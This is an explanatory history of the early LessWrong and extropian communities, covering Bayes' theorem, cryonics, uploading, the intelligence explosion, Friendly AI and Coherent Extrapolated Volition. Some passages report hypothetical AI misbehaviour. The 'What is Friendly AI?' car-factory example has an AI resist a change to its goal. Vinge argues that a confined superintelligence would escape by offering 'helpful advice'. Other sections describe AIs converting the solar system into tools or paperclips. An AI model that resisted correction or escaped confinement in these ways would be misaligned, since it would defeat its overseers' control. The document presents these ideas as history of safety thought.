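# The Early LessWrong Community: Cryonics, Transhumanism, Friendly AI and Rationality Writing Before Deep Learning

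## What the early community discussed, and the terms needed to follow it

LessWrong is a community blog and forum about reasoning, which Eliezer Yudkowsky opened in February 2009. Its founding texts, a long series of linked essays called the Sequences, teach people to notice their own biases and adjust their beliefs to fit the evidence. Readers of the essays also argued about topics that a course on cognitive bias does not usually cover: whether to have their bodies frozen at death, whether a computer could run a copy of a human brain, and how to build a superhuman AI that would not kill everyone.

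Part of the explanation is biographical. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with superhuman AI, in 2000, years before the blog. His main partner on an earlier group blog, Overcoming Bias, was the economist Robin Hanson, who had been thinking about copied minds for even longer. *Pattern Identity*, a critical essay on the subject, quotes a 1994 passage in which Hanson imagines billions of such minds living and working in a single high-rise building, under an artificial sun that rises and sets 260 times a day. The rest of the explanation is that the subjects share premises, which are easier to see once the terms are clear.

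### Bayes' theorem

Early members' standard for good reasoning was Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Yudkowsky's introduction to the theorem uses a medical example. In the abridged version, *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem* on the site Read the Sequences, 1% of forty-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer, and the test comes back positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of the women without it. The reader has to work out how likely it is that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

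It helps to imagine 10,000 women and count them.

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No cancer | 950 | 8,950 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,030 | 8,970 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,030 women with a positive test, 80 have cancer, and 80/1,030 is 7.8%. The theorem puts the same calculation in symbols, where the upright bar means "given":

P(cancer | positive) = P(positive | cancer) × P(cancer) / P(positive)

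The 1% is the prior probability, the estimate before the test, and the 7.8% is the posterior probability, the estimate after it. In the studies Yudkowsky cites, only about 15% of doctors got the answer right, and most answered between 70% and 80%. Most had replaced the prior with the 80% detection rate, when the test result should only have moved the prior upward. If one woman in a million had the disease, a positive result on a similar test would raise her chance to no more than about one in 100,000.

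The likelihood ratio determines how far the estimate should move. It is how often the evidence turns up when the belief is true, divided by how often it turns up when the belief is false. Here the ratio is 80/9.6, or about 8.3, so odds of 1 to 99 become 8.3 to 99. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence should not change the estimate. In the longer original version of the essay, *Bayes' Theorem*, Yudkowsky describes a test that comes back positive for 80% of sick women and 80% of healthy ones, and remarks that a random number generator would do the same job.

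This works for mammograms because people have counted the patients. There are no such counts for revival after cryonic freezing or for superhuman AI turning out well, so the prior is a judgement, and two careful people can start with very different ones. Yudkowsky was aware that priors are awkward. In his essay, he jokingly answers the question of where they originally come from with "Never ask that question", then gives the serious answer that priors are right or wrong about the world and that people can check them against it. People can do this for cancer rates, but it is not much help with an event that has never happened.

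Knowing the theorem was also a sign of belonging to the community. The original essay opens with jokes about friends in Bayes' theorem T-shirts and a boy who refuses to date anyone who "isn't Bayesian", and it tells newcomers, "Soon you will be one of us."

### Freezing and copying people

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and fixed intelligence. Cryonics is one of its older projects: preserving a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope that later technology can revive them. The best-known early case for it is Robert Ettinger's book *The Prospect of Immortality*, which he printed privately in 1962 and Doubleday published in 1964. (Evan Cooper wrote a parallel manuscript in 1962 and soon afterwards started the first cryonics organisation, according to Biostasis' *Ev Cooper's cryonics classic published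 online*. The word itself came in 1965, from Karl Werner, as Best, in *Cryonics*, a long set of questions and answers, records.)

The newsletter writer bheater, in *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?*, quotes the opening line of Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality*: "Most of us now living have a chance for personal, physical immortality." Ettinger based this claim on the fact that sufficient cold preserves a dead body indefinitely, and on the assumption that if civilisation lasts, medicine will eventually be able to repair almost any damage, including the damage from freezing. According to the jacket of the 1965 British edition, the freezing methods of the day were crude and did a great deal of harm, but a frozen body still had a better chance of revival than a rotting one. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish whether the chance is one in three or one in a billion.

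Most scientists who work with tissue would have put it near the bottom of that range, if not at zero. In *The Iceman*, an article about Ettinger, the historian Jill Lepore reports that laboratory scientists do not generally expect the dead to wake. In her account, thawing a frozen corpse produces mush, and even if a future science repaired every cell, the result would at best be a cadaver in good condition. The disagreement is about Ettinger's assumption. No experiment today can settle what medicine will be able to do in two hundred years, which made the problem attractive to people who liked to reason with probabilities.

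Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of the mind on a computer. Later writers kept returning to the description in *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) describes the procedure with the reader as the patient, awake on an operating table with the skull open. A robot surgeon places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain, measures the top few millimetres, and writes a program that imitates that layer. The patient can press a button to switch control between the tissue and the program, and should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the switch to the program permanent, removes the tissue it replaces, and moves to the next layer down. At the end, the skull is empty, the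 mind is running on the computer, and the patient has never lost their train of thought.

Moravec built the story this way to make an argument about identity. If no single step ends the person, it is hard to say when the person died. On his account, the owner can then speed the program up a thousandfold, store backup tapes against accidents, or run two copies at once, both of them "you". Anyone who finds the two copies absurd has a reason to doubt what the button seemed to show. Those who accept them are treating a person as a pattern that brain tissue happens to carry, and on that view freezing a brain preserves the person if a future scanner can still read its structure.

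Moravec also tried to estimate when hardware would match the brain. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each roughly ten times a second, and computer-vision programs of the time needed at least 100 instructions to reproduce each signal. Matching the retina would therefore take a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume, so Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise multiplier and arrived at 10 trillion instructions per second. Computing had been getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years. At that pace, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years, and a personal computer in forty. The multiplier is a guess that could be ten times too high or too low, but with costs falling that fast, such an error would move the date by less than seven years.

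### Machines that design better machines

An intelligence explosion is a process in which an AI improves its own design, each improvement making the next easier, until it far exceeds human ability. The name comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would be left behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

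The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the term. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline posted on LessWrong, Muehlhauser (2012) reports that Alan Turing already expected machines to take control in 1951, and that Good himself described the explosion in 1959. In a version from Good (1962), people build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend more money to build one with that of a baby. They educate the second machine, teach it how it is made and ask it for a better design.

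Good thought it more likely than not that all this would happen in the twentieth century. He also sounded hopeful, opening the 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine soon (quoted on the library site organism.earth). His argument gives a reason to expect improvement to continue, but not a rate, and a series of ever smaller improvements would also satisfy its premises. This gap later mattered a great deal, and Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of 2008 on it.

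The early community used "the Singularity" to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and the changes it would bring. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, established this usage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He noted that John von Neumann had already spoken of a "singularity" in the 1950s, though von Neumann apparently meant ordinary technical progress that kept accelerating. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essential feature because, he argued, people cannot forecast what minds greater than theirs will do. He listed four ways it might come about: a single computer, a large network that "wakes up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

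Vinge was much more pessimistic than Good about controlling such a machine. He thought locking it up would fail, and asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoners would come up with "helpful advice" that let them escape. He thought strict built-in rules would fail too, because they would make the machine less capable, and competition would favour whoever left them out.

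Yudkowsky responded by giving up on confinement and working on the AI's goals instead. Friendly AI is his term for an AI whose goals are built to be good for people and to stay that way as it improves itself. In April 2001 he announced a first draft of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* on the mailing list of the extropians, a largely libertarian group of transhumanists, in a message headed *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*. The finished version followed in June (Yudkowsky, 2001). It ruled out any safety method that depends on the AI being stupid or misinformed, since such a method fails once the AI improves. It also told designers to assume that nobody can restrain the AI by force.

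The institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), illustrates how an AI can go wrong without malice. An AI in a car factory has painting cars green as its highest goal, and the factory then decides to switch to red. The AI predicts that if the programmers change its goal, fewer cars will end up green. That is a bad outcome by its current goal, so it resists the change. The introduction proposes instead an AI that is unsure of its own goals. It would treat them as its best estimate of what the programmers meant, so a correction would be useful information about the goal. The introduction presents this as a small addition to the work of building an AI at all. AI alignment, the later and broader term, covers any effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, whether or not the system rewrites itself.

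The idea of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, made this seem more urgent than other good causes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined it in *Existential Risks* by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential disaster is global and terminal. He pointed out that people have learned to handle most dangers by trial and error, which doesn't work when no one survives to learn from the error.

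Bostrom ranked the sudden forms of extinction very roughly by likelihood. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, the world being a computer simulation that somebody switches off third, and "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. His example of the last was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. The definition is also transhumanist, because one of his four classes of existential disaster, the "crunch", covers futures in which human life goes on but never develops into something posthuman. A crunch would include a future in which people lived comfortably for a thousand centuries but stayed much like people today.

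### AI research from 2000 to 2011

While these arguments circulated, AI researchers were building narrow systems, each for one job such as filtering spam, recognising speech or ranking web pages. A program that did one of these jobs could not do the others. Neural networks, which are loosely modelled on nerve cells and learn from examples, were out of fashion, and many machine-learning researchers preferred statistical methods with tidier mathematics. Moravec had compared the learning of artificial nerve nets to that of slugs in 1989, and a few years later, in *The Universal Robot*, listed neural nets among the fads of the 1980s that gave good demonstrations and then stalled on real problems. Few researchers discussed general AI. The Singularity Institute conceded in *What is Friendly AI?* that every existing AI was a mere tool, and that the scientific consensus gave no current project a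 chance of growing into more. It called its own belief that true AI could arrive within ten years "confessedly unconservative", and in 2011 true AI still did not exist. The early writers therefore had no working example of what worried them. They argued from definitions and from comparisons with evolution, and they pictured an AI with a goal system that programmers would design on purpose.

### The story in outline

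- 1988 to 2005: The extropians bring cryonics, uploading and superhuman AI together in a magazine and a mailing list. Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute in 2000.
- 2006 to 2009: Yudkowsky and Hanson write on Overcoming Bias from November 2006. LessWrong opens in February 2009.
- 2008 to 2014: Members debate the intelligence explosion, emulation and cryonics, and start teaching rationality at workshops. The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.
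- 2012 to 2018: Neural networks begin to succeed on a large scale. Activity on LessWrong falls in 2015 and 2016, and a team under Oliver Habryka relaunches the site in 2017, as *A Brief History of LessWrong* recounts.
- 2019 to 2026: AI becomes the site's main subject.

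## 1988 to 2005: from the Extropians mailing list to the Singularity Institute

Max More moved from Oxford to Los Angeles in 1987 to work on a doctorate in philosophy. He already belonged to Alcor, an American cryonics company, and had helped set up the first cryonics organisation in Europe. His magazine *Extropy* first appeared in 1988. He and Tom Bell later founded the Extropy Institute, which started an email list for its members in the 1990s.

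More defined "extropy", meant as the opposite of entropy, as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. Nobody could measure extropy, so it was more of a slogan than a quantity. He set out the practical content in a list of principles, which he kept revising. The 2003 version has seven: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. In place of "open society", earlier versions had "spontaneous order", the libertarian idea that markets and other undirected systems coordinate people better than planners do.

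More said the principles did not commit anyone to particular technologies, but extropians kept returning to the same few because each made the others look more plausible. Cryonics needed a way to repair the damage from freezing. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler had suggested molecular nanotechnology, which would use machines small enough to rebuild cells molecule by molecule. If repair proved too hard, uploading was the alternative. Both required engineering far beyond that of the 1990s, which a superhuman AI might supply. People who came for one of these ideas soon encountered the others. Years later, a participant who had joined the list in the late 1990s could not remember how they came to join, but was fairly sure that nanobots or cryonics were involved.

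The magazine also covered idea futures, Robin Hanson's proposal to let people bet on disputed questions so that the prices would show the odds. Hanson, Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Hal Finney all wrote on the list. Finney was a programmer who later became one of the first users of Bitcoin, and Alcor froze him in 2014. In September 1998, members argued for two weeks about Vinge's Singularity. Finney discussed the analogy that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect, which would make it as hopeless for humans to study posthumans as for insects to study human society. Yudkowsky's contribution to a related collection of comments was limited to 1,500 words. He later wrote *Singularity Analysis*, a long web page answering Bostrom, Hanson, More and Vinge.

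Also in 1998, Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. It was a more academic branch of the movement and less libertarian than the extropians. Its journal published Bostrom's paper on existential risks in 2002.

### Shock levels and the SL4 list

Even extropians differed in how much of this they could discuss calmly, and in 1999 Yudkowsky devised a scale of "future shock levels" to describe the difference. Level 0 is everyday technology, level 3 includes nanotechnology and uploading, and level 4 is the Singularity. The Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation that Drexler chaired, published a notice titled *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, which says that people have probably found their own level when the ones below seem boring and the ones above seem flaky.

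Yudkowsky meant the scale to measure what no longer shocked a person. In October 2000, he complained in a message headed *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that nearly everyone was using it to describe what fascinated them instead. He put New Agers at around minus 3 by his original measure, since pyramids still impressed them.

The scale had a practical use. Yudkowsky thought most people could not reason coherently about technology several levels above what they were used to, so he started a separate list for those who could. The first email on SL4, short for "shock level four", dates from 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Two years later, announcing an online chat in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky explained that SL4 usually preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". (The chat ran on the Extropy Institute's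 server, so the break with the extropians was not a hostile one.)

A drawback of selecting for people who can discuss superintelligence calmly is that the list will also attract people who expect it and will tend to lose those who think the basics are wrong. In a comment on *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a later LessWrong post, a self-described former Singularitarian distinguished being comfortable with a wild scenario from believing it, a difference that the shock level scale blurs. The commenter added that if members regarded higher levels as more correct, it was the people at those levels who thought so.

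The post itself identifies another problem. If futurists spread their probabilities over many possible futures, an ignorant futurist would underrate many possible technologies but also overrate many impossible ones, so there would be no reason to expect the total to be low. Shock levels can track knowledge only if each person pictures a single future and fills it in as they learn more. The post makes an exception for level 4, which concerns the consequences of one technology, superhuman intelligence.

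The participant who joined out of interest in nanobots remembers people on SL4 arguing about whether advanced AI would be safe or dangerous by default, with Yudkowsky firmly arguing that it would be dangerous. That fits the list's later years, but when SL4 opened, he still believed advanced AI would be safe by default.

The participant also remembers a discussion of probability that exasperated Yudkowsky so much that he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem. According to LessWrong's history of the site, he was frequently disappointed by how people on the list reasoned, which later led him to teach rationality.

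### Superintelligence as fast as possible

The main source for Yudkowsky's change of mind is a series of autobiographical posts he wrote in September 2008. He relied on memory, as he found his old writing too painful to reread. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he admits that people who were there had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure of the order of events. However, documents from the time support the main points.

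In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes growing up believing that the good people were the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards, and that others were always trying to stop them. When he was nine, he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to predictions that the Earth was running out of resources. By the time he took up AI, he was suspicious of anyone who remarked that technology has risks as well as benefits. He assumed they wanted either easy applause or a ban.

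By 1997, he had an argument that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, in the sense that some outcomes really are better than others. If it has none, every outcome has a utility of zero and no choice matters. Writing EU for expected utility, and D for the difference that building the machine makes if life does have a meaning:

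EU(build) − EU(do not build) = p × D + (1 − p) × 0

The second term disappears, so people can act as though life is certainly meaningful. The young Yudkowsky argued that because philosophers had failed to work out the meaning in 2,500 years, people should build a mind that could. When told that the machine would kill everybody, he answered that either killing everybody was right or nothing was right, and if nothing was right, building the machine could not be wrong.

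The algebra is correct, but it doesn't determine whether D is positive. Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind that worked out what was right would feel compelled to do it. The calculation leaves out the possibility of a machine that understands human morality perfectly and is indifferent to it. He later noticed that the argument didn't depend on the zero, because the term would cancel in the same way if every outcome were worth 100. He had been treating utility as a substance that outcomes contain, when it is only a way of ranking them.

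He gave a more personal explanation on SL4 in December 2004, in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. His parents and other adults had repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, got used to arguing against it, and carried the habit over to AI.

He was also in a hurry, because he feared that weapons built with nanotechnology might destroy humanity before superintelligence arrived. In March 1999 he launched a mailing list for "Singularitarians". Its charter, *LIST: Singularitarians*, describes them as people who want to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible", and limits discussion to specific efforts and immediate choices, excluding futuristic debate. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes his plan at the time as an open-source Manhattan Project that would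 try every promising approach at once, including evolved programs and collections of rules of thumb that rewrote themselves.

The Singularity Institute came out of this plan. Yudkowsky co-founded it on 27 July 2000, with start-up money from Brian Atkins. Its purpose was to build the machine, and did not yet include making it safe.

### Creating Friendly AI

Yudkowsky's first, seemingly minor doubt also came in 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls thinking that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Given his premises, he could easily reply that if nothing is right, then respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But those people would still have a reason to back a rival project, and he hated the idea of humanity fighting over the Singularity. He also thought of Atkins, who was paying for the work and presumably did not want to die.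 Yudkowsky believed that someone who helps you for altruistic reasons should never have reason to regret it.

So he began designing a fallback morality, in case a superintelligence did not develop good motives by itself. The result was *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length work published in 2001. Drexler endorsed it. According to a short summary on the Alignment Forum, also titled *Creating Friendly AI*, the work is mostly about how an AI should hold and revise its goals, and much less about which goals it should have.

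Yudkowsky put the content second because, he wrote, twenty futurists would give twenty answers about what a perfectly friendly AI would do, and some of their disagreement would be about facts. He imagined a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both groups want fewer deaths and disagree only about which side is safer. A designer who writes "drive on the right" into the AI takes a side in that factual dispute. An AI given the goal of reducing deaths could instead use accident figures to work out which side is safer.

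He therefore told designers to first build a goal system with a top-level goal, in which the AI pursues other goals only because it predicts they will serve that one. For example, a hospital AI might save electricity to leave more money for medicine, but it would have no reason to do so when that would shut down a ventilator. The book also discusses a failure called the "subgoal stomp", in which a lesser goal overrides the goal it was meant to serve.

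The top-level goal also had to be open to correction, to avoid the car factory problem. *Creating Friendly AI* uses Bayes' theorem for this. When a programmer types that curing a disease is good, the AI treats the sentence as evidence about what its goal should be. It changes its estimate a lot in response to a careful programmer's statement, but very little in response to an obvious typing error.

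But the programmers might all be sincerely wrong. Yudkowsky's remedy was for the AI to work out what had produced their statements. He called the statements "anchors", and the influences behind them, such as a sense of fairness or a dislike of inconsistency, "shapers". An AI that learned the shapers could notice where the programmers had applied them badly. It could also check its own code this way, and should regard a line as a mistake if it had not come from the programmers' intentions in the way they supposed.

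This is a serious answer to the problem of a machine that defends a bad goal, but it assumes most of what would be hard to build. None of these safeguards can work until the AI has a good model of what its programmers meant and why, and nobody in 2001 could write a program with such a model. According to Alex_Altair's summary on the wiki page *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky thought that faster computers let programmers with less understanding build an AI by brute force, without making it any easier to build a friendly one.

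He did not yet draw the obvious conclusion from this. In 2001, he still described friendly AI as a contingency plan for the unlikely case that life was meaningless, and he still expected the institute to start coding as soon as it had enough money. He had dropped the open-source Manhattan Project but not much else. He later judged that having a fallback had let him admit the mistake a little at a time, first 10% and then 20%, and repair the argument for his old strategy after each admission.

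### The end of the old plan

Yudkowsky broke with his earlier thinking in late 2002, through work on a science-fiction story that he never finished. He had been writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and he thought of the two as opposites. For the story, he invented a third thing, a mindless physical effect that forced a particular outcome and so forced the events leading up to it. Comparing all three gave him the general idea of an optimisation process, which he defines in *My Naturalistic Awakening* as something that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

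The definition requires only that a system have a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function that scores the outcomes. It doesn't require wanting, understanding or wisdom. Such a system will steer towards whatever outcome scores highest, and with a different utility function it will steer towards a different outcome just as competently. His earlier argument had depended on intelligence producing good purposes by itself, but nothing in the definition would produce them.

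He then asked what his 1997 design would have done. He concluded that, as far as it was coherent enough to do anything, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, with computers that had no programs to run and stored energy that had no use, killing everyone in the process. That makes sense for a machine whose task is to discover its purpose later, since tools and energy are useful for almost any purpose.

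In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky says that this was when he finally stopped and admitted he was not ready to write code. He found this hard because people in the field gave credit for running programs, or at least for claiming to need only money. He had also never quite believed that a well-meaning project could end in extinction. Even the best available project could do so if it was not good enough.

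The post drew objections in 2008, when the institute had existed for eight years. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, called the strategy risky. He thought that someone working on friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. He also thought that friendliness would take longer to solve than the first powerful AI would take to build, so a cautious project was unlikely to finish first. Another commenter replied that there is no point in finishing sooner if the plan ends badly. Both can be right, in which case a less careful project finishes first and its AI is unsafe. A third, much ruder commenter compared Yudkowsky to someone who plans to spend a lifetime thinking about the Great American Novel and then write it down. The complaint that nobody could test work of this kind was fair.

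The 2004 message to SL4 shows how far the change had gone. Yudkowsky was answering a member who wanted to persuade investors that AI would be profitable, and he objected that the member's whole essay never mentioned self-improvement. He said he now intended to use only algorithms he understood, and he missed the days when he could "just throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem". When the member wondered what AI was likely to do, Yudkowsky answered that it would turn the solar system into paperclips.

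### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

*Creating Friendly AI* had mostly put off the question of what a friendly AI should aim at. Yudkowsky (2004) gave an answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where he also wrote that his younger self had not got the theory right in the earlier work, "not even close". He ranked choosing the aim as the second hardest of three problems. The easiest was keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrites itself, which he considered fairly straightforward in theory. The hardest was specifying any goal in a way that would not wipe out humanity. His example was an AI trained to make people smile, which might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

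Yudkowsky starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A does not help him. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

Yudkowsky told the designer to build an AI that predicts what everyone alive would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further in each other's company. The AI should then act where those predicted wishes agree. In one of his examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at himself if he hated less, so his volition does not include the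 murder.

How far to trust such a prediction depends on three measures. "Spread" is how unpredictable the wish is. "Muddle" is how much the wish contradicts itself, as with someone who would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something should also require much less agreement than bringing it about. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow, that is a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake there is, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it today. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

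All this was meant to keep programmers from writing down their own morality and getting it wrong. Yudkowsky asked the reader to imagine human psychology as a sum of 245 drives, of which the programmers copy ten. Even if they copied those ten well, the AI would completely disregard the other 235. He also wanted a rule that people with opposed values could accept, so he considered what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly feared making a mistake. Telling them to adopt his views would be as useless as their telling him to follow the Qur'an. He thought the only advice that would work in both directions was to distrust your present self and include everyone. He conceded that this does not make the programmers neutral, because "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

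Yudkowsky considered a system that would carry out each person's volition separately, but thought it a bad place to start. A collective process can decide to hand power to individuals, but a system built around individuals has no way to revise the rules between them, so the programmers would have to get those rules right the first time. He also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. But someone from 1800 shown the America of 2000 might well have rejected it, and he was unsure whether someone from the past should have that veto.

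He began to qualify the proposal within two days of writing it. He had confused a first process for asking humanity what it wants with a description of a pleasant world to live in. The rules about weighing agreement belonged in the description. In the first process, they could make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' initial design with something better, so he demoted them. He left the confusion in the published text to show that he was still working on it, and added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that he considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately. That is a little too strong, since he kept the central idea of a first process that could rewrite itself.

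The wiki also lists two larger problems, which are that human values may not converge and that nobody knows how to implement the scheme. Yudkowsky answered the first by proposing that the AI act only on the parts that do agree and leave the other options open. That is safe, but the AI will do little unless people agree on a lot. He had no answer to the second. In the essay, the AI does "something complicated" to turn a model of Fred's brain into Fred's volition. The proposal outlasted Yudkowsky's doubts, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics* (Tarleton, 2010) presents it as an alternative to programming any particular moral theory into a machine. Yudkowsky had warned readers in 2004 that arguing about what a friendly AI should want was "easy, fun, and distracting", because the designer's intentions would make no difference until someone solved the technical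 problem.

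## 2006 to 2009: Overcoming Bias, the Sequences and the founding of LessWrong

By 2006, Yudkowsky had a theory of how a superhuman AI could go wrong but very few people to work on it with. He had tried for years to build a movement directly around the Singularity, but it never caught on. So he began teaching the reasoning his argument depended on. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, a LessWrong post from 2009, he recalls that after years of "bogging down" he took on "the job of creating rationalists".

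Yudkowsky thought most listeners lacked the basics they needed to compare AI research that might prevent human extinction with charities whose beneficiaries are easier to picture. He explained in 2011 that his cause could not compete with curing rare diseases in cute kittens unless the audience already knew about errors such as scope insensitivity, the failure of concern to grow with the number at stake. One of his early essays describes an experiment in which researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People who respond to numbers this way will hardly worry more about billions of deaths than about thousands.

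He was open about wanting recruits. In *And say no more of it*, written shortly before LessWrong opened, he said one of his motives was to "produce rationalists" first and then try to recruit some of them. He thought this could only work if he also cared about rationality for its own sake and accepted that many of the people he trained would choose other causes.

Reasoning was also part of the technical problem, because anyone building a mind that forms accurate beliefs has to understand good reasoning precisely enough to write it as a program. Yudkowsky regarded friendly AI as the most demanding application of the same knowledge he was teaching people.

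### Hanson and the puzzle of disagreement

Hanson came to bias from economics. He wanted to know why people keep disagreeing when they could learn from each other. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) start from a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976 and explain it with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speeding away.

John and Mary each estimate the car's age, tell each other their estimates, revise them, and continue until neither changes. Suppose John ends up at X years and Mary at Y, and that both know this, know that the other knows it, and so on. Let C be the set of all possible situations in which that is the case. John may have had a clear view of the car in some of these situations and a good knowledge of cars in others, but his estimate is X in all of them. So X must also be the best estimate for someone who has John's prior and knows only that the true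 situation is somewhere in C:

E(age | C) = X

The same argument for Mary gives E(age | C) = Y. If the two started with the same prior, E(age | C) is the same number for both, so X must equal Y and they cannot agree to disagree.

Later researchers found that the result roughly holds even if John and Mary have some doubts about each other's honesty or make mistakes in their calculations. The shared prior is the assumption that matters most. Cowen and Hanson left open which differences between priors are rational and asked whether people meet the standards they apply to others. They concluded that people mostly don't. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten in their field. Cowen and Hanson suggest that people start out trusting their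 own reasoning over everyone else's, disapprove of others who do the same, and deceive themselves about it.

In Hanson's view, two people who start from different priors each need a good reason for preferring their own. This requirement is awkward for anyone who argues about cryonics or superhuman AI, because conclusions on these subjects depend so much on the prior. Hanson and Yudkowsky didn't meet it themselves when they argued about AI in 2008 and failed to converge.

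The paper thanks Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Finney, who had all written on the extropians' list. When Hanson got tenure at George Mason University, he chose his next project by polling friends, family and colleagues on ten options. Fifty-six people replied, and a book on disagreement narrowly beat one on idea futures, according to *Contrarian like a conformist* (Caplan, 2005).

### Overcoming Bias

The first posts on the group blog *Overcoming Bias* appeared on 20 November 2006, according to its LessWrong Wiki page. Three days later, a notice headed *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006) listed Hanson, Bostrom, Finney, Peter McCluskey and Yudkowsky among the people behind the blog. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford University, sponsored it.

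In his opening statement on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that minds have many natural tendencies towards bias and also tend to believe that they have already corrected for it. He proposed that people spend a little less effort on each particular topic and a little more on how to be less biased in general. By August 2007, he was arguing that this should be everybody's first cause. He reasoned, according to a summary on the economics site Econlib (2007), that people who disagree with you are usually more right than you think, so you should reduce your chance of being wrong before you attach yourself to any cause. The Econlib writer was not persuaded, and neither was Cowen. One difficulty with the argument is that it gives no stopping point, so someone who followed it strictly could spend a lifetime preparing to choose a cause. Yudkowsky already had a cause and was not going to do this.

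The blog had a few dozen authors, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. Yudkowsky published an essay almost every day for long stretches. On his personal site, he says he writes extremely slowly in a formal style and much faster in blog form. The format also suited a long argument, because each essay could link back to the ones it relied on.

### What the Sequences teach

These linked essays became known as the Sequences. Yudkowsky's *Rationality*, the edited book version, contains more than 300 of them, all from between 2006 and 2009. The earliest long series are about belief and evidence. Their main demand is that a belief should tell its owner what to expect, and what not to expect. One essay derives a consequence from ordinary probability. For any hypothesis H and any possible evidence E:

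P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

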